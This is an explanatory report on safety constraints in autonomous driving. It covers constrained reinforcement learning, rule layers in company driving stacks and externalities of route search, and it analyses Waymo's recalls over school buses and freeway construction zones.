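An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies under a limit of 8 violations. A reckless policy earns a reward of 90 with 12 violations, and a careful one 70 with 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the reckless policy because its reward is higher. If training has only these two policies to choose from, the penalty weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, and its step size $\alpha$ is 0.25, each round with the reckless policy raises $\lambda$ by 1. When $\lambda$ reaches 3, the reckless policy is worth 90 − 3(12 − 8) = 78 and the careful one 70 − 3(5 − 8) = 79, so training switches to the careful policy. That lowers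 $\lambda$ to 2.25, where the reckless policy is worth 81 and the careful one 76.75, so training switches back.

Real training adjusts a policy gradually and can settle between such extremes. But the policy may exceed the limit many times before it settles. The limit also applies only to the average, so a car could meet it by driving very carefully on empty roads and dangerously near schools. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes a single multiplier as unsuitable when every situation has to be safe.

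One remedy is to train a second network to give each situation $s$ its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this method for driving. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the multiplier also serves as a warning. Zero means the situation is safe, a moderate value means the car is at the limit, and a value above a set threshold means the policy cannot meet the limit.

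Xu and colleagues measured how much a safety term in training can achieve on its own, although they used a fixed penalty and not a multiplier. They trained ten policies with each of three penalties and ran them without a filter:

| Penalty in training | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Short time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier that looks one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
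| Barrier based on braking to a standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the training map, the best penalty reduced collisions by 94% compared with the time-to-collision penalty, and almost as many vehicles reached their destinations. On the new map, all the policies collided, and the best group had about 12 times as many collisions per kilometre as on the training map. A multiplier would probably not solve this problem by itself because, like a penalty, it enforces the limit only in situations that training covers.

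### Teaching the rules to the network

Rules can also act as a teacher. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, won a NAVSIM competition with a network that learned from human drivers and from rule-based scores. They wanted to avoid choosing trajectories with separate rules after the network had run, because training can't pass corrections back through that step. *Hydra-MDP++*, its successor, works as follows:

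1. The researchers take 700,000 four-second trajectories from recorded driving and group them into a fixed set of typical ones.
2. For every training scene, a simulator tests each typical trajectory against the rules and gives it a score for each rule.
3. The network learns to predict these scores from camera images, and also which trajectory the human driver chose.
4. On the road, the network predicts the scores for the current scene, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest combined cost.

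For a trajectory with a predicted human-likeness $S^{im}$ and predicted rule scores $S^m$ and $S^w$, the cost is

$$-\Big(k_{im}\log S^{im}+\sum_m k_m\log S^m+k_w\log\sum_w \omega_w S^w\Big)$$

The middle sum covers rules that act as penalties, such as avoiding collisions. The last term covers aims such as progress and comfort, each with its own weight $\omega_w$. The researchers tried many combinations of the constants $k$ and kept the best. The largest version scored 91.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM.

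The original rule scores missed some faults, so Li and colleagues added teachers for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. To add a rule this way, engineers must score the trajectories again and retrain the network, whereas a new check in a separate selector applies as soon as they install it.

The planner can also wrongly predict whether a trajectory obeys a rule. If the network gives a trajectory through a red light a compliance score of 0.05, and $k_m$ is 1, that adds 3.0 to the cost. This penalty is heavy, but the planner can still choose the trajectory. If the network mistakes the light for green, it may both favour the trajectory and predict a compliance score of 0.95, which reduces the penalty to 0.05.

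### What the companies have published

Waymo described its current design in a December 2025 post. The company trains large "teacher" models, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that can run in the car. The onboard model outputs trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks them. In an August 2026 post, Waymo added that this layer is also AI-based and tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo did not say in either post which laws the layer checks, what the car does after a rejection, or how many trajectories are rejected.

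It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo called it independent in August, but according to the December post, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the component and the layer rely on the same information about the road, they could miss the same hazard. The layer did not stop six Waymo cars from driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026.

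Zoox's August 2026 account of its approach to safety, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), describes an extra collision-checking layer that has its own perception and algorithms and can intervene if the main planner's trajectory is unsafe. Zoox claims independence for this layer more clearly than Waymo does for its own. But the account describes the layer only as a check for collisions, and doesn't specify how often it intervenes or how it weighs the risk of being hit from behind. The Next Web (2026) noted that Zoox doesn't publish its fleet's current safety figure, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) noted that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification.

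NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two planners in parallel. NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement describes an end-to-end system that does most of the driving and a "classical safety stack" that adds guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts. Neither source explains how the evaluator resolves disagreements between the two planners.

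Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has revealed less. Its February 2026 funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" but gives no details. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* found a "safety expert sub-system" in one of Wayve's diagrams but could not determine what it does. In 2024, Wayve wrote about an "Emergency Reflex" that could use additional sensors.

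Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described its design in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. One large network takes in camera video, navigation and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. It can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights and explanations in words, which engineers use to find faults. Each car has two chips that run copies of the networks and cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but probably not against a bad decision that both copies make. Elluswamy didn't describe a separate rule layer, but the cars may still have one.

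Mobileye's best-known publications on this subject are much older. A 2016 paper proposed keeping hard limits outside the learned policy, and a 2017 paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Mobileye firmly supported explicit rules at the time, but these papers don't establish what its current vehicles run.

### Can training replace explicit rules?

Tesla argues that many driving decisions are too subtle to write down as rules. Elluswamy's main example is a large puddle in the car's lane. The car can see that the oncoming lane is empty and uses it to go round the puddle. A checking layer with a simple rule against entering that lane would reject this sensible plan and send the car through the water. In a 2025 post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy wrote that training on human data teaches cars "values that are aligned with what humans value". But recordings of human drivers also teach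 cars bad habits, without anyone having to approve them first.

Elluswamy said that Tesla's system drove in China before training on any Chinese data, and that over 10 billion miles, driving with it was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. The safety figure is weak evidence about what the network could do alone, because most of those cars have a human supervisor who prevents some of the crashes the network would cause. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that any safety case for supervised driving has to treat the driver as part of the system, and that comparisons should use similar vehicles and drivers.

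Training experiments give better support because researchers can test the same planner before and after training. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores possible trajectories for efficiency, safety and rule compliance, then corrects the policy using the collisions and violations that happen when it drives in simulation. This improved three types of planner on the Bench2Drive test. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with a rule-based score as its reward. Without a separate check, the network scored 91.9 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers.

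The remaining errors are the main argument for a separate check. SimWAM's average collision score was 98.5 out of 100, so it caused a collision in 1.5% to 3% of the test scenes, while the human drivers caused none. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. Waymo has not published those tests, and Axios noted that stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record.

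Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is much stronger evidence about driverless cars than Tesla's supervised miles. However, it reflects the whole system, including lidar, detailed maps and restrictions on where the cars go, so we can't tell from it how much the validation layer contributes. Xu and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of a filter better, because poorly trained policies stopped colliding once they had one, even on a map not used in training. But the simulated vehicles knew exactly where the others were and which routes they would take.

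Waymo's and Tesla's approaches are more alike than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI points out that Waymo also trains its network end to end, passing errors back through all its parts, and that Tesla's network produces some of the same intermediate outputs as modular systems. The companies differ mainly over whether separate software should be able to reject the finished plan.

The case for such a veto is strongest for collisions and physical limits, which engineers can define precisely and check with separate sensors. It is weaker for rules with many exceptions, such as staying out of the oncoming lane, because checking them requires much of the judgement that builders hoped the network would learn. To judge whether the veto does more good than harm, outsiders would need to know how often a company's checker overrules the planner and how often it is wrong to do so. Neither Waymo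 nor Zoox gives those figures in its account of its design.

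## What do route costs leave out?

The filters and checking layers that companies put around a learned planner cover the next few seconds of driving. The route search has already chosen the streets, so these safeguards don't assess whether the car should be on a particular street. A robotaxi can drive a whole trip safely and legally and still be a nuisance, for example if it is the fiftieth empty car in an hour to turn round in the same cul-de-sac.

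### What goes into the cost of a road

In a route search, the simplest weight for a road is its expected travel time, but engineers can add other terms:

$$C(\text{route})=\sum_{\text{roads}}\big(t_e+\rho\,r_e\big)+\sum_{\text{turns}}p$$

Here $t_e$ is the time to drive along road $e$, $r_e$ is a risk score, $\rho$ converts risk into minutes, and $p$ is a penalty for a difficult turn.

If a graph has junctions as nodes and roads as edges, it cannot assign a penalty to a left turn, because the penalty depends on two roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) therefore represents each stretch of road as a node and each permitted turn as an edge. A forbidden turn has a reward of minus infinity, so no route can include it.

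Risk can enter as a multiplier. *Resilient Routing* (2026), which plans delivery routes, gives each road the weight

$$W=\text{distance}\times(1+\lambda\cdot\text{risk})$$

and runs the usual Dijkstra search on the result. With $\lambda=1$, a 2 km road with a risk of 0.5 counts as 3 km, so the search prefers a 2.5 km road with a risk of 0.1, which counts as 2.75 km. The risk in this case is predicted congestion. *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem* (2017) used the probability of a crash, and found safer routes for a fleet with little or no extra distance. It also warned that if most vehicles on a network did the same, the problem might move to other roads.

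*Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) uses hard limits instead of weights. Its model of a robotaxi company in Manhattan limits the travel time of every passenger's route and can also limit the number of left turns, as a rough measure of risk. Such a limit makes the search harder, because Dijkstra's algorithm, when minimising travel time, keeps only the fastest route to each junction. If the limit is three left turns and the fastest route to a junction already includes three, the search also needs to keep a slower route with fewer left turns.

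Finally, the route graph omits roads that are outside the vehicle's operating domain. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives a sample domain for a system that drives on German motorways. The domain excludes pedestrians and cyclists, winds of force 8 (about 74 km/h) or more, and very slippery surfaces. Excluding pedestrians and cyclists permanently removes every ordinary city street from the graph, whereas the wind limit might remove an exposed bridge only for an afternoon.

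### A ban that fills a residential street

Suppose 60 robotaxis an hour drive from a depot to the city centre, and each turn costs the equivalent of half a minute. They have three possible routes:

| Route | Driving time | Turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street | 7 min | 0 | 7 |
| Elm Street (residential) | 8 min | 2 | 9 |
| Ring road | 10 min | 0 | 10 |

All 60 cars take Main Street. If the company removes Main Street from the map because of roadworks or a flood warning, all 60 take Elm Street instead. None takes the ring road, because every car makes the same comparison and gets the same answer. Heavier traffic would slow Elm Street and spread the cars across both routes, but one car a minute is too few to cause a queue.

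Now suppose that Elm Street has 40 households, and that each passing car bothers each household as much as a 3-second delay would. One car then costs the residents 2 minutes in total and saves 1 minute compared with the ring road. Over an hour, the fleet saves 60 minutes and the residents lose 120. If $n_r$ cars take route $r$ at a cost of $c_r$ each, the full cost is

$$\sum_r n_r c_r+h(n_{\text{Elm}})$$

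where $h$ is the cost to residents. Each car's search compares only the values of $c_r$, so $h$ doesn't affect any car's choice.

If every car does the same harm, the company can fix this by adding 2 minutes to the cost of Elm Street. But residents may hardly notice ten cars an hour and strongly object to 60. A fixed penalty can't limit Elm Street to ten, because a penalty below 1 minute leaves all 60 cars there and one above 1 minute sends them all to the ring road. The company would have to count its cars and send ten down Elm Street and 50 to the ring road. A robotaxi company could do this because it controls every car in its fleet, but drivers choosing their own routes would struggle to.

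### What Google Maps learned from 110 million trips

The penalties can be learned instead of guessed, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers costs from the choices people make. Barnes and colleagues did this for the whole Google Maps road network, a graph of about 200 million nodes. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 stretches of road. The computation was spread over a large cluster and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

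A route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. A second measure, overlap, was the proportion of all the roads in either route that appeared in both.

| Cost function, cars worldwide | Exact matches | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The hand-set penalties covered features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned costs raised exact matches with drivers' routes by nearly seven percentage points, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested only in certain cities, the relative gain was 24.1%. About half of drivers still took a route that differed somewhere from the learned one.

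Much of the gain came from knowledge of particular roads. In nine test cities, a neural network that used general features, such as length, surface, speed limit and road type, matched 46.3% of routes. Adding a separate correction for every stretch of road raised this to 50.3%. The worldwide model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them these corrections.

The largest corrections often pointed to mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The route search sent people on a long, narrow detour, but drivers kept using the road, so the model learned to cancel the road's penalty. In Spokane, the map marked a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned to avoid that road.

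The model could correct the Nottingham error only because the gate counted as a penalty and not as a hard limit. If the road had been private and people were cutting through anyway, the trips would have looked the same, and the model would presumably have learned to send more cars through.

### Whose costs are missing?

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some costs that don't reflect what travellers want. For a city, a larger gap is that the model can learn only travellers' preferences. A driver may avoid a narrow street because it is slow and awkward, which also suits the people who live there. But if the street is quick and pleasant to drive along, the recordings contain no evidence that residents would prefer less traffic. The trips also came from people using navigation, so some of them were probably following routes that Google Maps had suggested.

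Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no say in the decision. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the example of a driver who joins a busy freeway instead of taking a slower back road. The driver arrives sooner but delays everyone behind by a few seconds each, which adds up to a lot of wasted time. If the driver takes the back road, other drivers benefit, but the people who live on it may not.

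*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how route-finding apps send long-distance traffic down roads that weren't meant for it, sometimes to save a negligible amount of time. The effects include noise, pollution, road repairs, danger outside schools and queues on the way to hospitals. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated city traffic with recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. As more drivers followed the recommendations, routes became concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic this reduced carbon emissions, but in heavy traffic the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more drivers followed the recommendations.

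People outside the app have few ways to change its costs. *POTs* (2018) discusses a town next to a busy route. The town tried to close its streets to non-local traffic, but the closure proved illegal. The paper proposes that such towns calculate the smallest set of changes to local roads that would make driving through town slower than staying on the highway. The app would then route its users elsewhere, even without its owner's agreement. The drawback is that residents would have to drive on the slower roads too.

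A cost learned from travellers hardly covers the driving a robotaxi does between trips, when nobody is in the car. Li and Zardini's model doesn't explicitly include these empty movements either. It chooses streets to maximise the company's profit from carrying passengers, and it tends to choose mostly the same ones from day to day. Over 31 days of Manhattan taxi demand, more than 90% of the streets it chose at least once appeared in over 25 of the daily solutions.

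### Battleview Drive, Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a cul-de-sac in north-west Atlanta, complained about empty Waymo cars that drove in, turned round and left. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. Residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but the large groups had started only in the last couple of weeks. Another neighbour said it was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area". Residents worried about pets and about children catching the school bus.

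The figure of 50 is a resident's count. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that residents' videos show more than a dozen cars, which supports the general account. When WSB-TV visited in mid-morning, it saw only one car, with a person in the driver's seat.

One resident put a neon children-at-play sign in the road, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in the street trying to turn round. The sign had in effect removed an edge from the graph, but apparently the routes of the cars behind weren't updated quickly enough to stop them from following the first one in.

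Waymo said it had already worked with its fleet partner "to address this routing behavior". It also told Fox News, in *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, that it keeps cars waiting in areas where people often hail them, and that this shouldn't burden residents. It did not tell FOX 5 Atlanta which routing behaviour had sent the cars to Battleview Drive, or how many cars were involved.

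Several causes could explain these facts. The company may have set a waiting area that included the street, or the route search may have assigned a low cost to turning round in the cul-de-sac. A closed road nearby or a map error could also have diverted the cars, as in the Elm Street example. The mention of a fleet partner suggests that instructions about where to send empty cars played some part, but this is weak evidence. Nothing published shows that a car exploited its objective or failed to recognise the dead end, since the cars turned round in it and drove out. The most likely omission is a cost that increases as one empty car after another uses the same street.

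The residents suggested that the cars stay on main roads unless they are picking someone up. A route search could easily include this rule by treating residential streets as closed to an empty car unless its next passenger is on one, but the cars would still need somewhere to wait.

### 15th Avenue and Westchester

San Francisco had a similar case in 2021, when Waymo's cars still had human drivers aboard. Residents of 15th Avenue said that up to 50 a day were turning round in their dead end and that this had been going on for six to eight weeks or more, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. Residents of Battleview Drive counted as many in an hour.

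This time Waymo gave a specific reason. 15th Avenue runs north across California Street, meets Lake Street and then ends at a gate to the Presidio, a large park (SFist, 2021). Lake Street was part of a city scheme to limit traffic on certain residential streets. Waymo said that cars heading north from California Street had to make a U-turn because of the signs on Lake Street (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). If so, a rule that protected one residential street moved the cars to the next one, much as in the Elm Street example. But this explains only why the cars turned round, not why so many went north of California Street.

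Empty Waymo cars have been parking in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. One resident told ABC7 Los Angeles (*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026) that from May they stopped outside his house six to twelve times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 in the morning. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alarms in bed. His camera recorded several of them trying to park in the same space. Parking was already scarce because people left their cars there to avoid airport charges.

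Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gets cars to passengers faster, and that studies show it reduces the distance they drive empty. This is plausible, since a car that isn't allowed to park has to keep moving or go somewhere further away. The complaints in Atlanta and Westchester may both result from the same choice about where empty cars wait. A city councilmember said the parking broke city law and that Waymo had agreed to stop staging cars in Westchester. Unless Waymo keeps fewer cars waiting, those cars will have to wait in another neighbourhood.

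### When the whole fleet does the same thing

A situation that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next, but cars with the same software tend to get stuck together. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco "became immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the fireworks and blocked key streets, according to a letter from the city's mayor quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Waymo cars had also caused gridlock during a power cut the previous December, because they couldn't get through junctions without working signals.

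When a single car stops because the way ahead is unclear, it delays the trip by a few minutes and is usually safe. If dozens of cars stop on the same few roads, they block those roads for everyone, including each other. The letter doesn't measure how much delay Waymo caused, and traffic that night was already very heavy. Uber, which had also blamed Waymo, competes with it for passengers in the city. In its reply, Waymo didn't address the blocked lanes and pointed to other big events it had served, including the Super Bowl. The mayor asked the state for a framework requiring the company to prove it can keep people moving before it deploys cars at such events.

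A company could also cause delay on purpose. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models a fleet operator that wants as many drivers as possible to let it choose their routes. Suppose there are two routes, and each day the operator picks one at random and fills it with its own cars, so that the crowded route takes 30 minutes and the other takes 10. Independent drivers don't know which route is crowded before they leave, so they average 20 minutes. The operator can give a customer who dislikes automated driving the faster route nine days in ten, for an average of 12 minutes. Customers who like being driven stay even though they get the slower route more often.

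In the model, this kind of unpredictability appears when people differ in how much they like automated driving and the operator maximises its market share. When everyone has the same attitude, the operator can often win the whole market by copying the routes that human drivers would choose. The model covers only parallel routes between one origin and one destination, and the analysis is mainly of cases where the fleet carries everybody. No robotaxi company is close to carrying everybody, and there is no evidence that any has tried to create this kind of unpredictability. Still, in the model, a fleet's objective can include other drivers' delay and reward that delay instead of penalising it.

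### Weather limits and freeway bans

Safety restrictions also change where cars go. Waymo's weather controls and map changes after the April 2026 flooding incident removed roads from the routing graph, some only in certain conditions. Each removal protects the car from one hazard and moves its trip to the next-best route. If there is no other route, the company has to refuse the trip.

The largest removal of roads so far came in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the halt covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while rides on ordinary streets continued.

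Any Waymo trip that would have used a freeway now either takes ordinary streets or doesn't happen. Traffic on ordinary streets is slower, so a crash is likely to be less severe, but the trip takes longer, passes people's homes, and has more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists along the way. Potter reports that before its cars can use freeways again, Waymo must prove they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. These conditions don't cover the streets that took the diverted trips, and Potter doesn't say how many trips were diverted.

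## When has one rule overridden another on public roads?

Months before California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, the company told NHTSA that its cars might be entering construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In an earlier recall, over school buses, Waymo said more definitely that one rule had overridden another. Zoox and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, have also filed recalls in which a sensible aim, such as keeping out of other people's way, led to a bad manoeuvre. Manufacturers write these recall reports themselves, so the causes they give are their own diagnoses.

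### School buses: a bad priority that prediction exposed

Texas law, like that of other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Both rules can therefore apply at a stopped school bus, but they conflict only if the software classifies the waiting car as impeding the bus.

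According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the features had been present for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that was yielding to a school bus as possibly impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

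Waymo doesn't describe the mathematical form of its rules, but a simple ranking can reproduce the fault. Suppose that the rule against impeding priority vehicles ranks above the rule about school buses, and that a plan scores 1 on each rule it breaks:

| Rule, in order of rank | Wait | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Don't impede a priority vehicle, with the old predictions | 0 | 0 |
| Don't impede a priority vehicle, with the new predictions | 1 | 0 |
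| Stay stopped for the school bus | 0 | 1 |

With the old predictions, the two plans tie on the higher rule, so the planner uses the school-bus rule to choose between them and the car waits. With the new predictions, driving on does better on the higher rule, so the planner chooses it without applying the school-bus rule. The rules were already in the wrong order, but this made no difference until the predictions changed.

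Weighted penalties can hide the same fault. If the penalty is 100 for impeding a priority vehicle and 50 for passing the bus, the car waits until it estimates more than a 50% chance that it is in the way. Engineers who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average could have missed the effect on this decision.

The first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the extended stop arm. Police issued no citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers identified the fault while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often.

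NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October. CarScoops reports that the investigation came after a Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm, then drove round it.

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix before the next regular update. The fix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, which had all been running the new software for at least three weeks. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault, but knew of 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

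The fix changed the priority so that a car should stay still for a school bus rather than move out of another vehicle's way. This protects against the same prediction error, because a car that wrongly predicts it is in the way should still wait. Waymo doesn't say whether it also corrected the predictions. The update included other improvements to driving around school buses, which Waymo doesn't describe, so outsiders can't measure the effect of the new priority alone.

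The documents contain clearer evidence of a wrong priority in this case than in any of the others. The prediction error triggered it, but the cars were already yielding to the bus, so they had not missed the hazard. Nothing in Waymo's report suggests that a policy had exploited its reward.

### Why did cars keep passing buses after the fix?

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, eight weeks after the fix, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that there was no school bus with active signals in view. NTSB investigators found that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop, facing the bus on an undivided road in clear daylight. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind, and a fourth passed it in the lane beside the Waymo car. When the Waymo car drove on, the driver behind it followed.

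Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the car moved to get out of anyone's way. The software could not reliably identify what the sensors had detected, so it sent a query to a human assistant, whose answer removed the reason for waiting. Both the software and the assistant failed to recognise the situation, and a different order of rules would not have prevented that. However, the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its investigation also covers similar incidents reported by Austin's school district, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

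In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the query's number as RQ26006 and its opening date as 6 November, based on the agency's document. News reports often give 9 November, when NHTSA announced it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. It replaces the October 2025 investigation, and NHTSA will use it to examine what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

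NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is hidden in the published document, so the majority is hard to interpret. If there were 40 incidents, with 15 in the roughly two months before the fix and 25 in up to a year after it, the monthly rate could have fallen from about 7.5 to about 2. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if it helped a great deal.

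The later incidents may also have had other causes. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, describes the recalled defect as one that made cars pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. But in its first investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about a broader range of behaviour, including passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm and passing one at any time while the arm was out. That range would include cases where the car failed to detect the bus, a fault the recall did not address.

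Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is weak evidence that the problem is over, because a citation requires someone to report or record the offence, and the first known event in Waymo's recall didn't lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of that period. Until NHTSA publishes the causes, the documents can't show whether the old priority fault remained in some form or whether most of the later cases resembled the one in Austin.

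### Construction zones: two causes joined by "and/or"

For freeway construction zones, Waymo gave two possible causes and did not apportion them. The dates below come from the recall report that it filed with NHTSA, as amended on 2 July 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
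| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to restrictions on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving starts to resume |
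| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

For Phoenix, the only cause Waymo's chronology gives is that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so the documents support treating this as a case of an unrecognised hazard. Waymo responded with measures to improve how its cars detected and reacted to closures, and then lifted the first restrictions.

Waymo blamed the Bay Area events on "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. All seven cars may have missed the closure, or all may have detected it and entered anyway. The cause may also have differed between cars, or both faults may have contributed to the same event.

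Waymo doesn't name the other hazards, but such a priority could go wrong, for example, if a car's lane is ending and there is a lorry beside it. The car can brake hard in fast traffic, squeeze in near the lorry or drive between the cones into an empty lane. If the planner puts too little weight on the cones, it will rate the empty lane safest because no vehicles are moving in it, even though there may be workers further along.

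A passenger's account is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached merging lanes. A car that had not recognised the closure might also behave erratically there, since the lanes on its map would no longer match the road.

The new software was meant to address both causes by recognising construction zones better and giving them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It would also slow the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, which could reduce the harm from either fault. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more help from remote assistants. Addressing both faults was sensible because the diagnosis was uncertain, but it meant that nobody could tell from the results which fault had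 mattered more.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. News reports often date it to 17 June, when Waymo submitted the NHTSA report containing the same "and/or" wording. However, NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June in its acknowledgement letter, four days after the decision to recall.

### The autumn incidents and California's ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

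KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports an incursion by three Waymo cars that week on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It also describes a Waymo car that appeared to try to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* explains that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic behind it. Officers use this to clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and police blocked it.

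Hogan thinks the software couldn't interpret an unfamiliar situation, which would make this an unrecognised hazard. But the car might have identified the police vehicle and still treated it as slow traffic to overtake, or prioritised its own progress. The published accounts don't include Waymo's diagnosis, so they don't support one explanation over another.

California's freeway ban, which also covers testing, took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told KQED that the department considered Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The spokesperson also pointed out that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events. Hogan dates Waymo's decision to stop using freeways nationwide to the following Wednesday, 18 November.

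On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Some reports date them to Friday 20 November, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the recalls on Thursday and announced them on Friday.

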